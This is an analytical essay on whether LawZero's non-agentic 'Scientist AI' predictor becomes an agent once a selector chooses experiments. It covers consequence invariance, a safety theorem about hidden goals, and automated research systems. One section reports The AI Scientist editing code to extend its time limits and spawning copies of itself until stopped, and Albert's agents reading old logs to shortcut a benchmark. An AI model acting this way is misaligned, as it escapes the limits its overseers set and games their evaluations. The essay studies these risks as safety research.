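LawZero's researchers accept that people can build an agent around their predictor. They argue that a properly trained predictor has no aims of its own, so the finished system pursues only the aims that people deliberately write into the surrounding code. This is a strong reply to the worry that the predictor has hidden goals, but a weaker reply to the objection that the system is an agent, because that objection concerns the predictor and the selector together.

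### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues describe three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the ability to prefer some outcomes and act accordingly, and intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. Removing any one should make a system much safer. Without affordances it can't affect the world, and without goals it has no reason to use its affordances toward any particular outcome. LawZero wants high intelligence with few affordances and no goals.

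The test of whether a system has a goal is whether it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. Suppose a classifier learns from 100 dead cultures that look alike, of which bacteria killed 60 and acid killed 40. If its training rewards only accurate probabilities, it gives bacteria a probability of 60%. It would give acid 60% if the numbers were reversed, so it treats the two causes alike. If the developers count every acid case twice, the classifier gives bacteria only 43% when bacteria killed 60, but gives acid 75% when acid killed 60. Fornasiere and colleagues count such a weighting as a preference.

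The selector favours neither answer to the laboratory's question, but adding it to the predictor strengthens two of the pillars of agency. The system gains affordances, because it can now order tests as well as output numbers, and it becomes more goal-directed, because it prefers tests that leave the staff more certain.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, suggests measuring agency in bits, by how unlikely random choices would be to achieve the same goal. In Go, perhaps one move in 100 is good enough, and a player needs about 100 such moves. Random play would succeed with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, or 664 bits. Choosing the best of 10¹² broth recipes takes 40 bits, about as much as six of those moves. However, Bengio is mainly concerned with systems that reach their goals despite opponents, and the recipe selector has no opponent.

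### The defences of 2025

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons to expect that training would not produce a hidden agent. One reason is that the training objective doesn't depend on anything the predictor does in the world. A predictor that learned from its errors after deployment could reduce them by making the world easier to predict. In his talk, Bengio adds that imagined feedback is also dangerous. If training rewarded a model for low expected future errors, biased predictions might increase its reward by leading its engineers to give it more computing power. He therefore rules out actual and anticipated interactions with the world during training.

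The objective also has a single best solution, the probability that follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Raymond D, who raised the example of the chess classifier, objected that a very capable system might choose among several world models that all fit the data, without anyone being able to tell. In principle, the Bayesian answer leaves no such choice. If one theory gives an untried test a 90% chance of a positive result, another gives it 10%, and the theories are equally probable, the correct answer is 50%, and 90% is an error. But real networks only approximate the correct answer, and they could make errors of this kind where nobody can check.

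Another defence concerns forecasts that affect the outcome they predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the predictor about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. This removes the incentive to steer events, but the answer may be wrong in the real world, where people act on it. Fornasiere and colleagues instead ask what the probability would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for different answers.

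Suppose the staff ask whether the cells in flask 12 will survive the week. If they hear a probability below 50%, they stop feeding the cells, which then have a 10% chance of surviving. If they hear 50% or more, they keep feeding them, and the chance is 80%. Both 10% and 80% are therefore correct once announced. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write this condition as

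q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here Q is the predictor, y is the statement, x is the context, and "do" means somebody sets the released answer to q. Training rewards the predictor for answering each hypothetical question accurately, not for choosing between 10% and 80%. The scaffold makes that choice using a written rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits least about the future, which here would be 80% because it is less certain than 10%. Whatever the rule, the choice affects whether the cells live. The method therefore moves a decision about the world from the predictor to the scaffold, where people can at least read the rule. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

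The selector's queries already have this hypothetical form, since they ask what a test would show if somebody ran it.

Finally, the predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a scheme in which one answer sets up a later one. But it could still have the same bias in every query, such as underestimating the danger of experiments that require more servers.

### Consequence invariance

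LawZero's later work extends the first of these defences into a general requirement called consequence invariance. Fornasiere and colleagues require that the predictor, and every update to it, be the same whatever utility anyone assigns to the effects of its answers. This excludes both ordinary reinforcement learning and training for anticipated future performance, "as in model-based planning".

That phrase applies only to how developers train the predictor, so it doesn't rule out what critics say the predictor and selector do, although it may seem to. A consequence-invariant predictor can still be part of a model-based planner.

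The requirement also covers how developers choose among trained models. Suppose they trained five predictors, tried each one in a laboratory and kept the one whose advice led to the most discoveries. That choice would reward discoveries even though no training step did. Bengio and colleagues forbid this in the 2026 safety paper and require developers to choose using measures computed from the fixed dataset. Developers can still include new laboratory results as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a later training run.

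They also define invariance mathematically. Consider any way of exchanging possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. An invariant predictor must give the exchanged question the same probability as the original. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a line, and announcing a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that it will move right makes that probability true. Left and right are otherwise alike, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

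Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z)

A predictor steering the point towards +5 would announce 3/4 at both +3 and −3. The two values add up to more than 1, so the predictor breaks the rule. A predictor steering towards 0 would announce 1/4 at +3 and 3/4 at −3, which the rule allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In a second example, the positions form a circle and the point starts at a random one. An invariant predictor then can't steer towards any particular position.

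Exchanging bacteria and acid doesn't change the selector's preference for certainty, just as exchanging left and right doesn't change a preference for the middle. A symmetry test based on exchanging bacteria and acid would therefore find no goal in the selector, even though it strongly pursues information.

Goals could also come from the training data, since people write for their own purposes and a model that imitates their text may imitate those purposes. LawZero therefore labels most text as something that somebody said. If a company claims that a compound binds to a protein, the dataset records only that the company made the claim, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. Users can then ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say next.

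### The safety theorem

Training that rewards only accuracy might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this, assuming a guardrail checks the predictor's answers.

Designers first name a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a chosen limit. We can apply the same check to the laboratory's orders. Suppose the chance of a toxic leak is 0.1% with no order and 16% if the staff receive the order for the highest-scoring broth. The log-odds rise by 5.2, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 blocks the order. An order that raised the chance to only 0.12% would add 0.18 and pass, but thirty such increases in a row would bring the chance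 to 19%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the risks from acceptable answers can add up in this way, and they need a separate assumption that the whole series would be safe if the predictor were ideal.

They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, by more than a second threshold. They then group all possible predictors into bands with similar training losses. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

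P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof only adds up the bands, so nearly all the difficulty is in showing that these two numbers are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that can seriously harm its users' mental health only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 of its messages to each of 100 people. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

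But the estimate depends heavily on whether the errors have a common cause. If one random network in a million had a single flaw that made it underrate this harm everywhere, R_shell would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely without raising its loss.

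Proponents expect C_bad to be small because, under consequence invariance, training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. Such predictors might still share some feature that training does favour. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it doesn't by itself guarantee a useful limit, and nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

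Readers who doubt the claim about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal Bayesian answer, and the guarded system is then safe if the ideal predictor would be safe. This result doesn't guarantee safety during training, before the predictor gets close to the ideal.

The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not ordinary errors, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also uses the ideal answer given the available data to assess risk, and that answer may miss a hazard. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the laboratory's problems. A single wrong forecast might cause a toxic leak without any coordination, and the selector might take a battery from another laboratory's freezer even if every forecast were correct.

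### Agency as a matter of degree

Raymond D's criticism of the 2025 paper started an online discussion about which kinds of training produce agents. Another commenter defended the general approach, arguing that a dangerous agent becomes more likely as training depends more on outcomes, measures them over longer periods, connects the system more tightly to the world and puts more of the world between the model and the outcomes.

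At one extreme, developers might train a system to raise a company's share price by taking many actions a second for years. If the system became competent, it would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for current language models is far from this extreme, because the tasks are shorter and less closely connected to the world. At the other extreme, a system's training depends directly on its outputs and not on what those outputs cause. The commenter conceded that people might use some scaffolding to turn such a system into an agent, but thought it important that they could choose not to.

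Raymond D agreed that agency is a matter of degree and that LawZero's proposals probably reduce it, but argued that the paper drew too sharp a line and that its protections would fail against superhuman capabilities. People could build an agent by accident once a predictor's answers regularly affected the world, even if the predictor received no feedback. A system that predicts agents also has to learn how agents achieve their goals. If it learned to predict deceptive agents, it might apply what it knew about deception to itself.

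A third commenter pointed out that if less agentic training is also less efficient, developers will need more computing power to reach a given ability, such as finding a cure for cancer, and that the extra computing power may bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew how large the net effect would be. To illustrate, the commenter imagined drawing networks at random until one had a low loss, and doubted that people would consider this safer than ordinary training. The later safety theorem depends on a similar case, since R_shell is the share of dangerous predictors among random networks with similar losses.

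A predictor trained on fixed data is near the bottom of this scale. Adding the standard one-step selector doesn't raise it, because the selector isn't trained. A policy trained on the results of year-long campaigns in a real laboratory would be much higher, even if it used the same predictor. But the scale describes how likely training is to create an agent, so it's of little use for judging a planner that engineers write by hand, and the selector is a simple planner of this kind.

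### Who plans the experiments now?

LawZero's researchers have changed how they describe the system's role in experiments. The 2025 paper proposed a system that generates experiments for people to run. In his talk later that year, Bengio described a theoretical scientist who doesn't plan experiments, though he added that people could later use the system to plan them. Fornasiere and colleagues then described a system that runs no experiments and averages over rival theories. They add that users have no way to give it a drive to resolve uncertainty.

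This is true of the predictor. But a laboratory could provide the channel by adding a selector, and the whole system would then be trying to settle the question. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves say that scaffolding can easily give goals to a language model that has none as a predictor.

In the safety paper, Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI system has to run experiments and look for information. They reply that explicit scaffold code or people can do this while the predictor stays honest. They allow the system to use a tool only if it reduces the predictor's approximation error on the current query. A simulation could meet this condition by bringing the predictor closer to the correct answer for the data it has. On a strict reading, a plate doesn't meet it, because the new data change the correct answer. If a learned component chooses the tools, they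 want it trained to improve how well the predictor does on its own training objective. Such a component would resemble the early curious agents, which received rewards for improving their world models.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the safety paper, likewise assigns searches and tool use to separate code that people can audit. It says that the safety case doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, and that LawZero is currently researching such extensions.

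Bengio and colleagues concede the structural part of the agent objection. They write that the assembled system may be agentic even if the predictor isn't, and that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". In a talk, Bengio said that a scaffold could turn the predictor into an agent by querying it about what an agent would do to achieve a goal. He regards this as acceptable in principle because people would control it, and he worries mainly about agency that nobody chose. He also warned that people who build such a scaffold will have to deal with instrumental goals again.

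The separation still has a safety benefit. The staff can read, change or delete the selector's objective, which they couldn't do with a goal hidden in the predictor's parameters. They can also ask the predictor whether an order is dangerous. That check would be much less reliable if training had given the predictor a goal that the order affected.

But reading the objective doesn't show everything the selector will try to influence. The code never mentions incubators, so the staff would have to run the selector or work through its predictions to learn that it prefers the incubator with the backup battery.

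## What language-model research systems show

Programs that choose their own experiments have existed for more than twenty years. In the older ones, a short formula ranks the candidates, as in the standard selector. In most of the recent ones, a language model takes the results so far as input and chooses the next experiment, so one network serves as both predictor and selector.

### A robot that grew yeast

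*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot that worked out which yeast genes make which enzymes. It grew yeast strains that each lacked one gene on media containing different nutrients. If a strain grows only when the medium contains a certain nutrient, the missing gene probably makes an enzyme that yeast needs to produce that nutrient.

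The predictor was a logical model of how yeast makes three amino acids. The researchers left out of the model which gene makes which enzyme. A logic program generated possible gene-enzyme links that would explain the growth seen so far, and the model predicted whether each strain would grow if a given link were true. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight strains and nine nutrients. Testing each strain with one or two nutrients at a time gave 360 possible experiments, which would have taken the robot more than 180 days. The most expensive nutrient cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest.

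Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, set out the rule that chose among them. It picks the experiment e with the lowest value of

score(e) = C(e) + C̄ × [p(e) × J(growth) + (1 − p(e)) × J(no growth)]

C(e) is the cost of the experiment, C̄ is the average cost of the others, and p(e) is the predicted probability of growth. J is roughly the entropy of the hypotheses that would remain, and estimates how many more yes-or-no experiments would be needed to single one out.

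Suppose eight genes are equally likely to make an enzyme, and the other experiments cost 200 each on average. An experiment that costs 50 and splits the genes into two groups of four leaves about two more experiments to run, so it scores 450. An experiment that costs 10 but tests only one gene leaves about 2.6 more on average, so it scores 535. The robot runs the first experiment because its score is lower, even though it costs five times as much as the second.

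The program compares single experiments and uses entropy to estimate the cost of the rest, because minimising the expected cost of the whole campaign exactly, with a recurrence like the Bellman equation, would take too long to compute. It reached a given accuracy at a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) reports that in a test of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, the best needed about as many rounds as the robot.

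The same group's next machine, Adam, went into service at the end of 2005. It could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and people only had to supply yeast strains and consumables. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. They consider one of its conclusions incorrect. Adam inferred from tests with 11 nutrients that a gene encodes a certain enzyme, but the gene also helps to regulate metabolism, which could explain the same results. Adam's model didn't include that kind of regulation, so Adam couldn't identify experiments that would test for it.

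Adam closely fits the description in the agent objection, since it predicted results, scored experiments and ran them without anyone approving each one. But every experiment it could choose tested a yeast strain in a nutrient solution, so it could not choose to change its own equipment or budget.

The division into two parts is older still. Ideker and colleagues, whose work Sverchkov and Craven review, wrote a program for mapping gene networks and called its parts the "predictor" and the "chooser".

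### Twenty questions

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model as the predictor. Its main test is 20 Questions, in which the program has to identify, for example, a celebrity. The program first prompts the model for a varied list of possible celebrities, removes those that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes questions. For each question and each celebrity, the program gets the probability that the model gives to "yes". Ordinary code uses these probabilities to compute each question's expected information gain, and the program asks the question with the highest.

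In an example from the paper, asking "Is this person European?" gains 0.80 bits of information. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain in advance, but asking gains only 0.01 bits because the answer stays uncertain even when one knows who the person is, as with the coin toss in the laboratory.

Choudhury and colleagues also replaced parts of the program one at a time. The table gives success rates averaged over six language models and three sets of 100 targets (animals, celebrities and things).

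| How the program chooses its next question | Average success |
|---|---|
| The model writes a question | 30% |
| The model reasons in writing, then writes a question | 40% |
| The model picks from a list of candidate questions | 39% |
| Code picks the candidate with the most uncertain answer | 58% |
| Code picks the candidate with the highest information gain | 71% |
| The same, but without removing celebrities that conflict with earlier answers | 27% |

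The third and fifth rows use the same method to generate candidates and track beliefs, so most of the difference between them comes from the selector. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at picking questions. The last row shows how much a selector depends on its belief state, since the right formula did slightly worse than no formula when the beliefs were bad.

A language model also doesn't quite match the predictor that the theory assumes. The proof that a selector cannot favour an answer requires a single consistent joint distribution, but sampling a celebrity and then an answer from a language model gives different joint probabilities from sampling them in the reverse order. BED-LLM gets a consistent distribution by always starting with the celebrity when it scores questions, so the score favours no celebrity. After a real answer, however, it keeps the celebrities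 that still fit and asks the model for more instead of applying Bayes' rule, so its beliefs can still drift towards a particular celebrity.

BED-LLM is the closest working example of a separate predictor and selector. Its only actions are questions in a game, which a second language model answers. People decide what it should find out, it looks only one question ahead, and no part of it trains on the answers. Choudhury and colleagues note that the same method could choose which documents to retrieve or which external functions to call, which would give it many more ways to act.

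### Searching for surprises

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that, unlike most, doesn't need a person to supply the question. People give it a dataset, for example on mortgages or freshwater fish, and a budget of 500 hypotheses. A language model proposes a hypothesis and an analysis that could test it, writes and runs the code, and interprets the output.

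The program receives a reward when a result is surprising. It prompts the language model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. Suppose 8 of 10 answers are yes beforehand and 1 of 10 is yes afterwards. The program adds these counts to a neutral starting point and gets an average belief of 75% before the test and 45% after it. The belief has crossed 50%, so the reward is 1. If three of the later answers had been yes, the second figure would have been 55% and the reward 0.

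A tree search then decides which earlier hypothesis to build on, with surprises as its reward. Unlike MuZero's search, it doesn't forecast what an analysis will show, because running one takes few resources and leaves the data unchanged. AutoDiscovery therefore resembles a model-based planner less than the laboratory's selector does. It is more like a system that learns by trial and error, although the language model's parameters stay fixed.

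The reward is a measured change in belief, so a programming mistake that produces a startling figure gets the same reward as a discovery. Agarwal and colleagues asked people to check 175 tests on one dataset, and about 98% were valid and correctly programmed. But tests with mistakes may be overrepresented among the surprising results that the search selects. If 2% of 500 tests contained a mistake and every mistake caused a surprise, there would be 10 false surprises, or a tenth of the total if the search found 100.

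AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods with the same budget, and came first on 17 of 21 datasets. Annotators with graduate degrees in science or engineering were surprised by 67% of the findings it classed as surprising. That share was 11% when the program instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising. As in BED-LLM, a formula based on the model's answers worked better than the model's verdict. The annotators found the results of both methods about equally interesting and useful, so the formula helps more with finding surprises than with finding important questions.

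AutoDiscovery chooses its own questions, but people set its general aim. They wrote the reward and told the language model in its instructions that it is "a curious researcher".

### When the language model decides

In many other systems, no formula chooses the experiment. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a program, from the company Sakana AI and two universities, that automates machine-learning research. Language models propose ideas, change and run experiment code, then write and review a paper. People supply the starting code and set time limits.

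*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that the program mostly reworked the code it was given. The experiments for five of its twelve ideas never ran because it couldn't fix the errors. Another experiment was supposed to compare four settings, but the program used the same one throughout and didn't detect the mistake. A successor, The AI Scientist-v2, adds a tree search. Agarwal and colleagues list this version, along with Google's AI co-scientist, among the systems that rely on people to filter their hypotheses.

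Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, find the same few components in most such systems. Fixed code retrieves papers, runs tools, passes work between copies of a model with different roles, and keeps a shared record. Kosmos, for example, maintains a record of findings that its developers call a structured world model and credit with keeping 200 agent runs coherent. This record does not predict what an experiment would show. People chose the problem and supplied the data for Kosmos, and for Robin they also did the laboratory work.

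The British research funder ARIA built a system called Albert to test whether language models can discover laws they have never read about. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) put Albert in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. One copy of the model, the Theorist, proposes hypotheses and tests. Another, the Director, chooses which to pursue and when to stop, and a third, the Technician, operates simulated instruments.

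With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in the world of causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal rules but only two in chemistry. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. These are the best of three runs, and Rowstron and Chadha didn't subtract points for false rules.

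In a second task, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into a good material, and each experiment after the first fifteen had a cost. When the models could also write code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini 3.1 found better materials but spent far more on the search. Both models ran in the same program, so the difference came from how each chose experiments. People can only infer each model's rule for choosing experiments from the results, whereas they could read the rule in a written selector.

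*Infinity Machine* (2026) goes further and lets an agent choose the problem. In one run, the agent had to find an open problem in mathematics, quantum information or computer science whose answers a program could check exactly, and improve on the best known result. It chose a problem about the largest possible set of code words and cited a record of 215. An auditing step revealed that somebody had already published a set of 223. Without that step, the agent could have rediscovered a published result and reported it as a new record. After this correction, it failed to find a set of 224.

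The table shows how these systems divide the work.

| System | Fixed code | What a model supplies | Who sets the question | Who or what runs the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and its predecessor | Cost rule | Predictions from a logical model | Researchers | A laboratory robot |
| BED-LLM | Information gain and choice of question | Hypotheses, questions, answer probabilities | Researchers | A second language model answers |
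| AutoDiscovery | Surprise score and tree search | Hypotheses, tests, beliefs | The program, within a given dataset | A computer, on existing data |
| The AI Scientist | Starting code and time limits | Ideas, code changes, papers | The language model, within the starting code | A computer |
| Albert | Roles and instruments | Hypotheses, choice of test, when to stop | Researchers | Simulated instruments |
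| Infinity Machine | Spending limit | Problem, search, audit | The agent, within a general goal | A computer |
| Kosmos | Shared record | Analyses and reports | People | A computer, on data people supply |
| Co-scientist and Robin | Passing work between roles | Hypotheses and, in Robin, experiment designs | People | People |

### Time limits and old logs

Some of these systems did things their builders had not intended. When The AI Scientist's experiments ran too long, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that started a new copy of itself, and the copies multiplied until somebody intervened. In a third, it saved its progress after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the system, describes the same incidents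 and states that the code still has little direct sandboxing, meaning barriers that keep a program away from the rest of the computer.

The extended time limit looks like the control incentive on the incubator. An experiment that stops early may yield no data, so a selector could have reason to choose a longer limit if its list allowed this. A simpler explanation is that programmers often raise a time limit when their code exceeds it, and a language model trained on their code may do the same without pursuing any goal beyond fixing the error. The other two incidents fit careless programming better than a search for information, since neither the extra copies nor the saved files would have taught the system anything. *AI Finds A Way* adds that the builders had allowed the program to modify its experiment code. The program may not have distinguished the parts it was supposed to change from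 the limits on its work.

Albert's behaviour is closer to what an information-seeking selector would do. In early runs, agents could access the logs of previous attempts, and some tried to read them instead of discovering the rules through new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, because the logs were relevant evidence. They then separated the runs so that later agents couldn't see earlier results.

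A selector that had the option to read the old logs would probably choose that first. If the logs reveal three of the five rules, reading them gains more information than any single measurement could. An agent that wanted information only to score well on the benchmark would read them too, so this behaviour doesn't show whether the agent's goal was information or a high score.

### Not built for autonomous discovery

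Bisht and colleagues argue that current systems are useful collaborators but can't do natural science on their own. They define autonomous discovery as the whole research cycle, including choosing a problem worth solving. People now make that choice before the system starts, and they tend to pick problems that are easy to measure. Models also learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratories. Training on human preferences makes their suggestions more conventional. Most benchmarks test single predictions, so they don't show whether a system can revise its conclusions during a long investigation.

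To test whether models suggest similar ideas, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four providers about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses. For the materials papers, answers from different providers' models had an average similarity of 0.64, on a scale where identical answers score 1, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from one model were about as varied as 2.9 completely different ones. Using ten models instead raised this only to 3.6.

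When a language model's suggestions overlap, a selector has less to choose from. Picking the best of ten distinct hypotheses is a selection of 3.3 bits, but if only 2.9 are effectively different, it is about 1.5 bits. The recipe selector could make a 40-bit selection because somebody had defined its list mathematically, and ten suggestions from a language model don't allow a selection of similar size.

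Bisht and colleagues also cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Systems like these are poor examples of an agent that maximises information, so we can learn little from their failures about how a competent one would behave.

The paper's conclusion is about whether a system can do science without people. It doesn't refute the agent objection, because a system can pursue a goal without being able to choose a good one. A chess program, for example, plays to win without deciding whether chess is worth playing.

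One proposed remedy supports the critics. Bisht and colleagues want future systems to keep an explicit record of their beliefs, update it after each result and choose the next experiment by expected information gain. They suggest a Bayesian network that assigns a probability to every hypothesis. This design would join a belief state to a selector, and they recommend it as a step towards autonomy.

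Bisht and colleagues also argue that larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough. Rowstron and Chadha's results suggest otherwise, since Albert's scores rose considerably with new models over about six months while its structure stayed the same. But Albert's instruments respond quickly and its task is clearly stated. Bisht and colleagues accept that autonomy is easier where results can be checked quickly, as in mathematics. They doubt it more for work such as developing battery materials, where making a single sample can take months and the measurements need interpretation.

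### Separating choice from training

None of this behavior shows that choosing experiments turns a predictor into an agent. The language models had already learned from text by people who pursue goals, work around obstacles and exploit loopholes. Developers often train such models further with reinforcement learning, which can strengthen whatever behavior earns a high score. Their instructions also give them a task. Any of these factors could explain why a system extends a time limit, even if choosing experiments contributed nothing.

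Ríos-García and colleagues' study suggests that success depends much more on the model than on the scaffold, the program around the model. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. These figures measure success, not misconduct, but they are a reason to suspect the model first as the source of misconduct.

Some systems lack this prior training. The yeast robot used a logical model and a fixed rule, and exploring agents such as MAX learned from their own experience rather than from human text. But these systems had little opportunity to misbehave, because none had a time limit it could edit or old logs it could read.

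A better experiment would give the same options to three systems with different training. The first would be a predictor that learns only from records of experiments. The second would be a language model trained only to predict text, and the third would be the same model after reinforcement learning. Each would work with a fixed schedule of tests, a one-step selector and a selector that plans a whole campaign. In some runs, the two language models would also choose for themselves. The options would include ordinary tests as well as extending a time limit, reading old logs and switching off a monitor.

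The researchers would also vary whether these extra options helped. Suppose the program stops every experiment after 12 hours, but a plate takes 18. Extending the limit provides no information by itself, but it lets the system get the plate's 0.53 bits. In other runs, the plate takes only 6 hours, but the program still displays a warning about the limit. A system that seeks information should extend the limit only when the plate needs it. One that has learned to raise limits whenever it sees a warning would extend it in both cases. This applies the test of agency based on whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects.

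We can work out part of the result in advance. If extending the limit and running the plate are separate items, the extension is like installing the better plate reader. A one-step selector does not choose it, but one that plans two steps ahead does when nothing better is available. This holds whichever predictor supplies the forecasts. If it happened with the predictor trained only on experiments, that would confirm that a reason to change the equipment doesn't have to come from human text or reinforcement learning.

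It is harder to predict whether any system would do things that bring no information, such as switching off a monitor that doesn't affect the tests. If only the language models did this, the cause would probably be their earlier training. If it became more common after reinforcement learning, that stage would be the most likely cause. Researchers would first need to check that the predictor trained only on experiments can forecast the effects of each option, because otherwise it might leave the monitor alone only because it can't predict what switching it off would do.

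The experiment could also test whether choosing data changes the predictor. One copy would train on results that its selector chose, and another on results from the fixed schedule. If the first became worse at forecasting tests its selector rarely ordered, that would only show a gap in its data. Consistent forecast errors that led to more equipment or a longer campaign would be more worrying. A third copy could start with the same parameters and train the same way on the first copy's results, without choosing any of them. If training rewards only accuracy, the first and third copies should end up the same, so any harm would come from the data, not from choosing it.

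Parts of this experiment already exist. Choudhury and colleagues compared selection by a formula with selection by a language model while keeping the rest of the program the same, but they measured only success, and every option was a question. Albert has virtual worlds and instruments, and researchers could replace its Director with an information-gain formula. They could then restore reading the old logs as an option, with useful contents in some runs and random numbers in others, and compare when the formula and the language model selected it.
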